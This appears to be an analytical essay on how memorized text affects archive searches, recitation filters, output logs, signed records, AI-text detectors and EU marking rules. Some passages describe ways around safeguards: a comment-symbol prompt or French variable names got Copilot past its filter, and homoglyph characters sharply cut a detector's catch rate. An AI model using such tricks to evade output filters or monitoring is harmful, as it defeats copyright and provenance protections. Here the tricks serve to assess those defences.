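A search for passages from published books shows how much an exact match can miss. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and colleagues searched two web archives for the 50 longest passages their fine-tuned models had reproduced from each book. One archive holds 3.71 trillion tokens and was part of the training data for OLMo 2, and the other holds 4.51 trillion and was used for OLMo 3.

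With exact matching, the researchers found no match in either archive for about 61% of the passages and about 90% of those longer than 150 words. When they ignored capitals and punctuation, the average share without a match fell to 26%, and the share for passages over 150 words fell to roughly 13%.

Much of the text that seemed to be missing was therefore present, but with different typography. One passage from *The Hunger Games* was on a website that used a different style of quotation mark. The archive contained a passage from *Divergent*, but even the looser test counted it as missing because page formatting interrupted the text.

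Longer passages are more likely to fail an exact search even if the archive contains all of them. If each word has a probability q of differing in some small way from the archived copy, a passage of n words matches exactly with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1.5%, a search would find 74% of 20-word passages but only 10% of 150-word passages. Real differences are not independent, since a website usually changes every quotation mark or none, but the calculation shows that a search can miss 90% of passages even when fewer than 90% are absent.

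Liu and colleagues use the search to argue that the models trained on whole books, not just on excerpts from websites. They also found 80 of their 81 test books in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection, and call the combined evidence circumstantial. The passages still missing after the looser search support the argument only weakly, because the *Divergent* example shows that the search missed some that were there. Finding bestsellers in large pirated collections is also unsurprising, and doesn't show which developers used those collections.

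The study's measure of how much of each book the models reproduced has also drawn criticism. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that it counts matches of only five words, when the usual minimum is about 37, and that a model could assemble such short matches from the plot summary in its prompt. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on machine-written stories, the measured share of *The Handmaid's Tale* it reproduced rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest run of copied words stayed at 18. The study's researchers also did not test the measure on books too new for the models to have memorized.

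Cooper accepts that runs of hundreds of words in a single output are memorized. The archive search's results for long passages are therefore more trustworthy than its 61% average, which may include phrases short enough to produce without memorization. Any blocks that the researchers pieced together from several outputs would also be unreliable evidence, however long.

A checker can avoid most of the typographical failures by searching for short pieces of a text. To find test questions that had leaked onto the web, Xu and colleagues looked up the 50-character string starting at each word of a question and calculated the share of strings that appeared in the archive. They called a question "dirty" if the share was at least 80%. One changed letter in a 1,000-character passage would stop about eight of the roughly 160 strings from matching, leaving a score of about 95%, whereas an exact search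 for the whole passage would fail. A single string this short can match by chance, so the checker should look for many strings that appear in the same document in the same order.

### Filters that stop a recitation

Providers can run a similar search before a user sees the output. In June 2022, GitHub gave users of Copilot, its coding assistant, an option to block suggestions that match at least 150 characters of public code, ignoring whitespace (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022). Copilot can now show the matching files and their licences instead of blocking the suggestion. GitHub says under 1% of suggestions match. It updates the search index every few months and leaves out private repositories and code published outside GitHub.

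Google's Gemini models can stop with the code RECITATION, which Google Cloud says means the content "potentially contains copyright violations". When Liu and colleagues tried to extract books from Gemini 2.5 Pro, it often returned an empty answer with this code, the book's title, and the start and end positions of the matching text. They conclude that Google keeps copies of these books in the system that runs the model. Google must at least have an index detailed enough to identify a book and a position in it, though the index need not store readable text.

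A filter of this kind detects matching words but doesn't establish that they came from the model's memory. In *finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum, Daniel complains of RECITATION stops in a legal assistant that analyzes contracts, leases and police reports uploaded by users. The text was in the prompt, so the model could have copied it from there. OpenAI's filter seems to work similarly. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) reports that the filter also interferes when a user pastes in a newspaper article and asks a GPT model to repeat it.

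Ippolito and colleagues built a stricter filter to find out what exact matching misses. Before the model outputs a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a run of ten tokens that appears in the training data. If so, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

A Bloom filter, a compact table of bits, made the check fast. The software converts each forbidden phrase into several positions in the table and sets the bits there to 1. To check a new phrase, it computes that phrase's positions and reads their bits. If any bit is 0, the phrase is definitely not on the list. If all are 1, it probably is, though other phrases may have set the same bits. The table took up only 1.6 gigabytes for 800 gigabytes of training data because it covered only phrases that occur repeatedly. Unlike Google's index, it can't identify the source of a match.

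This filter blocks every run of ten stored tokens, but a model can copy nine tokens, change the tenth and repeat, producing text that is 90% identical to the original. The models in the experiment sometimes did something close to this, changing punctuation, misspelling a word or replacing "and" with "&", and a reader would still recognize the passage.

Copilot's own filter had the same weakness. It blocked the famous inverse square root function from the video game *Quake*, but when the researchers started the prompt with a comment symbol, Copilot wrote out the entire function as comments. When they gave the variables French names, it continued the function with French names. In other cases, Copilot's output passed the filter without any such trick, for example when it reproduced a software licence with small errors.

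In the Wikipedia test by Cooper and colleagues, OLMo 2 32B could reproduce 2.57% of sequences at least nearly verbatim. An exact check finds only 1.42% of sequences, even when it allows for random sampling, so it would have missed about 45% of those the model could reproduce.

A newer approach is to rewrite the copied parts. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a Bloom filter to find quotations in a finished answer, then has a model rephrase them. It repeats this until no quotation exceeds a set length, and it can refuse to answer if that fails. In tests on two sets of news articles, the longest run copied from the expected continuation was 542 characters in one set and 314 in the other without protection, 73 and 164 with the token-by-token filter, and 54 and 50 with rewriting. The guarantee on quotation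 length covers only works in the filter, and a close paraphrase still passes.

These filters also affect later checks. A small error that gets a passage past an exact-match filter will also hide it from an exact-match archive search. But thorough rewriting should make the passage easier for a trained classifier or a watermark test to identify as AI text.

### Logs of a model's outputs

Providers could also store everything their models output and let people search it. Krishna and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* as a way to catch reworded AI text. The software compares the submitted text with every stored output and flags it if the closest one is similar enough. One version compares meanings, and another, which worked better, compares words and gives more weight to rare ones.

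The method always matches an unaltered output, because the log contains it. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also detected 97.8% of GPT-2 XL answers that another model had heavily reworded, compared with 55.8% for a watermark. Enlarging the log from 1 million to 15 million outputs lowered the detection rate for paraphrases from 98.3% to 97.3% for text resembling old books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for text resembling Wikipedia. Short paraphrases were much harder to detect, and the method found fewer than a quarter of those 20 tokens long.

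A log of a model's outputs includes memorized text, which a watermark can't mark because reciting a passage leaves the model no choice of words. But once a recitation is in the log, anyone who quotes the same passage will match it. If a chatbot recites the Gettysburg Address to one user, a student who later copies the speech from a history book will match the log exactly.

For a popular chatbot, this will happen with almost any famous passage. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT had about 2 billion visits a month in 2023. If only one visit in a billion produced a certain passage, a month's log would have an 86% chance of containing it at least once:

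1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(2 × 10⁹) ≈ 1 − e⁻² ≈ 0.86

Once the passage is in the log, any copy is certain to match, whether it came from the chatbot or a book. The likelihood ratio of a match is then 1, so the match is no evidence of where the copy came from. The 1% false positive rate doesn't reflect this problem because the test used ordinary human answers and articles, not famous passages that the model had already recited.

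The paper acknowledges the problem in an appendix, with the Gettysburg Address as its example. It suggests that providers also search the model's training data. If a text appears in both the training data and the log, the model probably memorized it. Memorization explains why the log contains the passage, but it doesn't show whether the student used the chatbot. A provider that follows the suggestion should therefore remove the label "AI-generated" from such a text, but not label it "human" instead.

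Krishna and colleagues also suggest letting teachers limit a search to the period of an assignment, mainly to make it faster. This would also reduce accidental matches, but not enough for famous texts. At the same rates, two weeks of outputs would still have about a 63% chance of containing the passage. A match in the student's own account would be much stronger evidence, because the passage would rarely be there unless the student had asked for it. But searching the account would expose private conversations, and the student could have used a different one.

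A log search can also wrongly suggest that a chatbot wrote a person's text. If a student asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an essay, the chatbot repeats the essay with a few changes, and the log records the student's own sentences as output. No archive would contain those sentences, so a search of the training data wouldn't show that the student wrote them. The provider would have to check whether the sentences were already in the prompt.

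Errors in a recited text could help show whether it came from a model or from the original. For example, if a submitted text repeats GPT-4's omission of "signature" before "yellow cabs", it more likely came from the model's version than from the New York Times article. Several shared errors would be stronger evidence than one, since people also make small mistakes when copying. The provider would need to keep the exact text of each output, because a record of its general meaning would not preserve the omission. Checking for errors also wouldn't help if the model had recited the text perfectly.

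Logs also have wider gaps, because each provider can search only its own outputs and nobody keeps a central log of what people generate with open-weight models on their own computers.

### Signed records

A provider or a writing program can also attach a signed record to a text when the text is created. The software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and uses a secret key to sign the hash along with details such as the date and the name of the model. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the record and that the text hasn't changed. The C2PA standard for "content credentials", used mostly for images and video, works this way.

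Signing the output avoids two of the problems with memorized text. The signature doesn't depend on the wording, so it works even if the model had only one possible next token. A student who copies the Gettysburg Address from a book also doesn't acquire a chatbot's signature. A signed recitation is good evidence that a model output that particular file, but it is no evidence that the model composed the words unless the provider has also searched for an older source.

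But the record is attached to the file, and people usually move text by copying and pasting, which leaves the record behind. Software can also hide a record in the text itself as invisible characters. These sometimes survive pasting, but retyping the text or removing unusual characters deletes them. Readers therefore can't tell from a missing record whether a person or a chatbot wrote the text, since most human writing has no record either.

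A provider could instead publish the hashes of its signed outputs so that anyone could look up a pasted text. The lookup would have the same flaw as a log, since a student's exact copy of a famous speech has the same hash as the chatbot's copy. It would also be more fragile, because changing a single comma changes the hash.

Word processors could sign a record that a person typed a document over several hours. That would help a falsely accused student, but someone could also produce such a record by typing out a chatbot's answer.

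### Combining the two searches

Searching both an archive and a log can give four combinations of results. The table applies when both searches allow for small differences in wording and everything in the archive is older than the first language models, since a newer archive may contain AI text.

| In the archive? | In the log? | What this establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A person composed the passage, and the provider's model has output it at least once | Whether this copy came from the model or from another source, such as a book |
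| Yes | No | A person composed the passage, and the log has no record of the model outputting it | Whether someone copied it directly or another model recited it |
| No | Yes | The provider's model has output the passage | Whether the model composed it, recited a source missing from the archive or repeated a user's own text |
| No | No | Neither search found a source | Whether the passage is new human writing, another model's output or a copy of an unarchived text |

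## What memorized text does to the monitoring of AI content

Outsiders can rarely search an AI provider's logs, so most organizations that monitor AI text rely on detectors. Researchers use them to estimate how much of the web is AI-written, developers to clean training data, and schools, publishers and platforms to judge submissions. Text that a model has copied from a person causes a different error in each case.

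### Estimates of how much text is AI-written

The share of documents that a detector flags is not the share that machines produced, because the detector misses some machine text and flags some human text. Let p be the share of documents that come from machines. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of machine documents that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of human documents it flags. The total share flagged is then

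q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a detector with a TPR of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.01 flags 10% of documents, the estimate is 0.09/0.97, or 9.3%.

Suppose that 5% of the machine documents are complete copies of human texts, and that the detector flags only 1% of these copies, the same rate as for other human writing. Its true TPR is then 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.9315, and the estimate should be 0.09/0.9215, or 9.8%. A researcher who measured the TPR only on text that models composed would get an estimate half a percentage point too low.

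The 9.3% estimate is the share of documents that a model composed, because copies make up 5% of the 9.8% and the remaining 95% comes to 9.3%. It is too low for a researcher who wants to know how much text machines posted, whoever composed it. That researcher should divide the estimate by 1 − m, where m is the copied share of machine documents.

In practice m is probably tiny. If one machine document in 10,000 were a complete copy, which is about the rate of 1,000-character matches in ordinary answers, the estimate of 9.3% would rise by about 0.001 percentage points. The rate on published pages could be higher, since people choose what to post, but a rate of 5% would be 500 times the rate assumed here. Anyone who wants to fill a website with other people's articles can also copy them with simple software instead of a language model.

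The largest recent estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, which analyzes 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. It estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of eligible pages contained text that a model had generated or edited. The study corrects for false positives and false negatives, using error rates that vary by language and, for false positives, also by kind of site. Its limitations section discusses pages that a crawler can't reach and posts too short to score, but not copied text. A page that a model recited from memory should count as AI text under the study's definition, "generated with or revised by language models", but a trained classifier would probably label it human.

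Other uncertainties in the estimate are much larger than the one from copying. The study's main detector, an open model from Pangram, caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text when the researchers left out test sets that overlapped with its training data. Including those sets would have raised the figure to 89.9% and lowered the estimate of AI text by roughly a fifth. For copying to have the same effect, a fifth of all machine-generated documents would have to be copies.

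Memorization could also raise the measured false positive rate. The researchers measured it on pages from before 2022, when nearly every flag had to be an error. Their second detector, Binoculars, used the Falcon models, and developers often train language models on text from the same archive as these pages. If the Falcon models had memorized some of the old pages, Binoculars would flag those pages more often than new human writing, and the correction would subtract too much. The effect on the final estimate is probably small because Binoculars contributed little to it. On the web pages, the model estimated the difference between Binoculars' true and false positive rates at between −0.06 and 0.04, so Binoculars flagged human and AI pages about equally often.

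The worked example above closely matches another prominent estimate. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran the open Pangram model on 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 and flagged 10%. According to the methodology that the Pew Research Center published with the essay, the model also flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of them probably in error. The essay reports the flagged share without correcting it, and neither document mentions copying.

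The correction requires the detector's TPR on these pages, which nobody knows. If the TPR is 98%, the estimate is 9.3%. If it is 72%, roughly what the open model achieved on one benchmark in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the estimate is 12.7%. The benchmark test used a different threshold, so 12.7% is only an illustration, but the difference between the two estimates is several times what 5% copying would cause.

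The two studies' estimates also differ by far more than copying could explain. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates 32.8% for English-only pages in August 2026, more than three times Pew's flagged share. Both studies used the same archive and open detector, but they selected pages, extracted text and set thresholds differently.

The same arithmetic applies to newspapers. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* cites an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025, in which roughly 9% showed signs of AI use. Researchers can also estimate the share of AI text from changes in word frequencies, without judging individual documents. But an article that a model copied from memory has its human author's word frequencies, so this method would count it as human too.

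### When a whole website is memorized

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classifies whole websites instead of single pages. It runs Binoculars on 15 pages from each site, and a simple classifier uses the distribution of scores to decide whether the site's prose is mostly machine-written. It found that 20.9% of the sites Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 were mostly machine-written. He and Govindan consider this a lower bound, since Binoculars misses text from the newest models.

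The classifier missed about 15% of machine-written sites and mislabeled 0.7% of human-written ones when it was trained on one page per site. Combining 15 pages per site cut those rates to about 1.5% and 0.12%.

Judging a site by the scores of many pages works because most errors affect only some of the pages. It fails when a site consists of text that the scoring models have memorized. He and Govindan found that their system had labeled htmlbible.com, a human site that hosts the Bible, as machine-written, an error they attribute to memorization. Nearly every page of such a site is likely to score too low, so scoring more pages would strengthen the wrong verdict.

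We can learn little from the study's low miss rate about the opposite case, a machine-run site that posts copies of human text. To create machine-written test sites, He and Govindan had a model briefly describe each original page, then generated a new page from the description alone, so the new pages were very unlikely to repeat the originals.

### Filtering training data

When developers filter AI text out of their training data, memorized text can lead to opposite errors, depending on the detector. A likelihood-based filter may discard famous human texts, while a trained classifier will probably keep copies of them that AI systems have posted.

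At an error rate of 0.12%, a developer would lose about 1,200 of every million human websites, which is a small share of the text. But the texts at greatest risk are those that people reproduce most, such as scripture, laws and classic literature. A filter that works on whole sites would also remove any notes or commentary published alongside them.

Keeping a machine-posted copy does less damage because the wording is still human. The main harm is that it adds another duplicate, and duplicates strengthen memorization, as the experiment by Wei and colleagues showed. This could create a cycle in which a model reproduces a passage, someone posts the output, and the next model trains on the additional copy.

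The effect of one more copy depends on how many already exist. Kandpal and colleagues found a thousandfold difference between sequences with ten copies and sequences with one, which would fit a rate that grows with the cube of the number of copies. If that relationship held more widely, an eleventh copy would raise the rate by about 33%, but a 501st copy by only 0.6%. Models mostly recite passages that already have many copies, so each new posting would probably add little. This is an inference from experiments on single models, since neither study followed a recited passage from one model's output into another model's training data.

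Removing duplicates before training would stop most of the cycle, but near-verbatim copies could remain, and they can also spread errors. If GPT-4's version of the New York Times article appeared on enough websites, a later model might learn to write "yellow cabs" without the word "signature".

A list of exempt human texts suits this purpose well. The developer could keep one copy of each listed text and run the detector only on the rest. Letting through a model's copy of a listed text does no harm here, because the developer wants to keep the wording no matter who posted it.

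### Schools, publishers and prizes

In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award. A journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of the story as AI-generated. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the author denies using AI, and there was no conclusive finding at the time of writing. Emily (2026) notes in *Pangram is not an oracle* that publishers have also denied book contracts to authors accused of using language models.

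These disputes are about whether a verdict of "AI" is a false positive, but memorized text also makes a verdict of "human" misleading. Emily defines "synthetic" text as the output of a language model and "authentic" text as something a person wrote. If a chatbot reproduces a published story and someone enters it for a prize, the text is both. A trained classifier would probably label it human. That would be correct about who wrote the story, but the entrant would still have submitted a chatbot's output.

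Low false positive rates make this problem worse. Emily cites a company test in which Pangram 4 flagged none of 25,996 student essays, and warns that perfect results are often a sign of a flawed evaluation, such as one whose test data leaked into the training data. If the result is sound, it benefits students who write their own work, but it also means that a second student could submit an exact copy of any of those essays without Pangram flagging it.

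*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) proposes that an institution first decide how many false accusations it can tolerate, then set the detector's threshold to stay within that limit. It recommends a strict limit for schools. Of the three commercial detectors and one open detector it tested, only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% and still catch nearly all the AI text.

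That detection rate doesn't apply to copied text, because Jabarian and Imas told the models not to duplicate the original wording. A detector set to flag at most 0.5% of human writing would also catch at most about 0.5% of copied human essays. A school that lowered the threshold enough to catch half of the copies would also flag half of its students' own work.

A school that cares about originality therefore needs a plagiarism search as well as a detector. If the search finds an unattributed source, the student should have to explain it, regardless of the detector's result. The school should also remove properly marked quotations before running the detector, since they can distort the score in either direction.

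### Platforms that screen posts

Websites that screen users' posts need even lower false positive rates because they check so many posts. Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, aim for 0.1%, since a wrongly flagged user may lose a review or an account. At that rate, their detector caught 55.5% of machine-written texts in a test where most had been disguised, for example by paraphrasing.

At such a strict setting, an account that reposts old human reviews would almost always pass, whether a language model or a simple script copied them. The website can catch this more reliably by comparing new posts with its old ones.

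Replacing Latin letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets can defeat both checks. The post looks normal to a reader but splits into many more tokens. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, this trick reduced Binoculars' detection rate from 75.5% to 4.2%. It should also stop a scoring model from recognizing a passage it has memorized, and an exact search from finding the source. Converting the characters back to ordinary letters raised the detection rate to 56.3% without adding any false positives among 7,521 human texts. A platform should convert them before it runs either check.

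### Providers that monitor their own models

A company that checks its own chatbot's answers already knows that a model generated them. It needs to find out whether the model copied them from its training data, because copying might break copyright law or expose personal information.

When copies are rare, a trained classifier's verdict of "human" is a poor sign that an answer was copied. Suppose the company checks a million answers, 100 of which are complete copies of human texts. With the error rates that Pangram reports for version 4, the classifier would rate nearly all 100 copies as human, but also 0.34% of the other answers, or about 3,400. Only about 3% of the answers rated human would then be copies.

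Even that is far better than choosing answers at random, where one in 10,000 would be a copy. But the classifier is less useful for finding copies when users ask for imitations of an author's style. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed about 10% of imitations. If it missed 10% of all composed answers, only about one "human" verdict in 1,000 would be a copy. The classifier would also overlook most partial copying, because an answer with one recited paragraph would usually still be rated mostly AI.

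The company can also look for low perplexity, using its own model's probabilities. This avoids relying on a scoring model that has memorized different texts. But low perplexity has other causes, such as the model repeating text from a user's prompt.

Neither score identifies the source, and the company needs to know the source to decide what to do. Reciting a software licence is usually harmless, but reciting a chapter of a recent novel may not be. A detector could help choose which answers to check with a slower search for near-verbatim matches, but only a search can find what the model copied.

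### Legal duties to mark AI text

The main legal duty to mark AI text in the European Union comes from Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It requires companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the outputs in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect them as artificially generated or manipulated. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until December 2, so the duty now applies to both. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that providers don't have to mark content that was in circulation before August 2.

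The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how providers can comply. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organizations had done so by the end of July, according to the Commission's page about the code. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate.

For most content, the code requires two kinds of marking, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Providers must watermark any plain text longer than 200 tokens, although the code allows for the watermark being less reliable than in very long text.

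The outputs in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment were also 200 tokens long, and the recited sports report showed no trace of the watermark. A chatbot could run watermarking software on every answer and still output a page of memorized text without a detectable mark.

The code's rules for providers don't mention text a model has copied. The article refers to "the outputs of the AI system", which on a literal reading includes a recited poem. A provider could object that a poem written by a person is not "synthetic" text. It could also point out that the law requires marking methods to be effective only "as far as this is technically feasible", and that watermarking a recited poem may not be feasible.

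Metadata would work in some cases. If a user exports the recited page as a PDF or Word document, the provider can sign a record that its system generated the file. But the required record only shows whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated. On a recited page, that label would correctly identify the file's source but mislead readers about who wrote the words. The code encourages but doesn't require providers to add more detail about where content came from.

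The code also lets providers watermark text after the model has written it, but rephrasing a recited answer to add the watermark would replace the copied wording.

The code's testing rules could hide the problem. When providers test how reliably they can detect their marks, they should, as far as possible, use data the AI system was not trained on. This helps prevent inflated results, but it steers the tests away from passages the model has memorized. The code also requires tests on content of different lengths and kinds, so a provider could include requests to recite famous texts and report those results separately.

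Methods that might help with recited text are optional under the code. Providers may log their outputs, but logging can't replace marking. The code also allows detectors that work without a mark, though it describes them as not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements. Providers may restrict watermark checks on plain text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results can be misleading.

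Article 50 separately requires organizations that use AI systems to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone has editorial responsibility for it. Under this rule, a newspaper could publish an old article recited by a chatbot without an AI label, provided that an editor had reviewed it and the newspaper took responsibility for it. The original author might still have a claim for copyright infringement.
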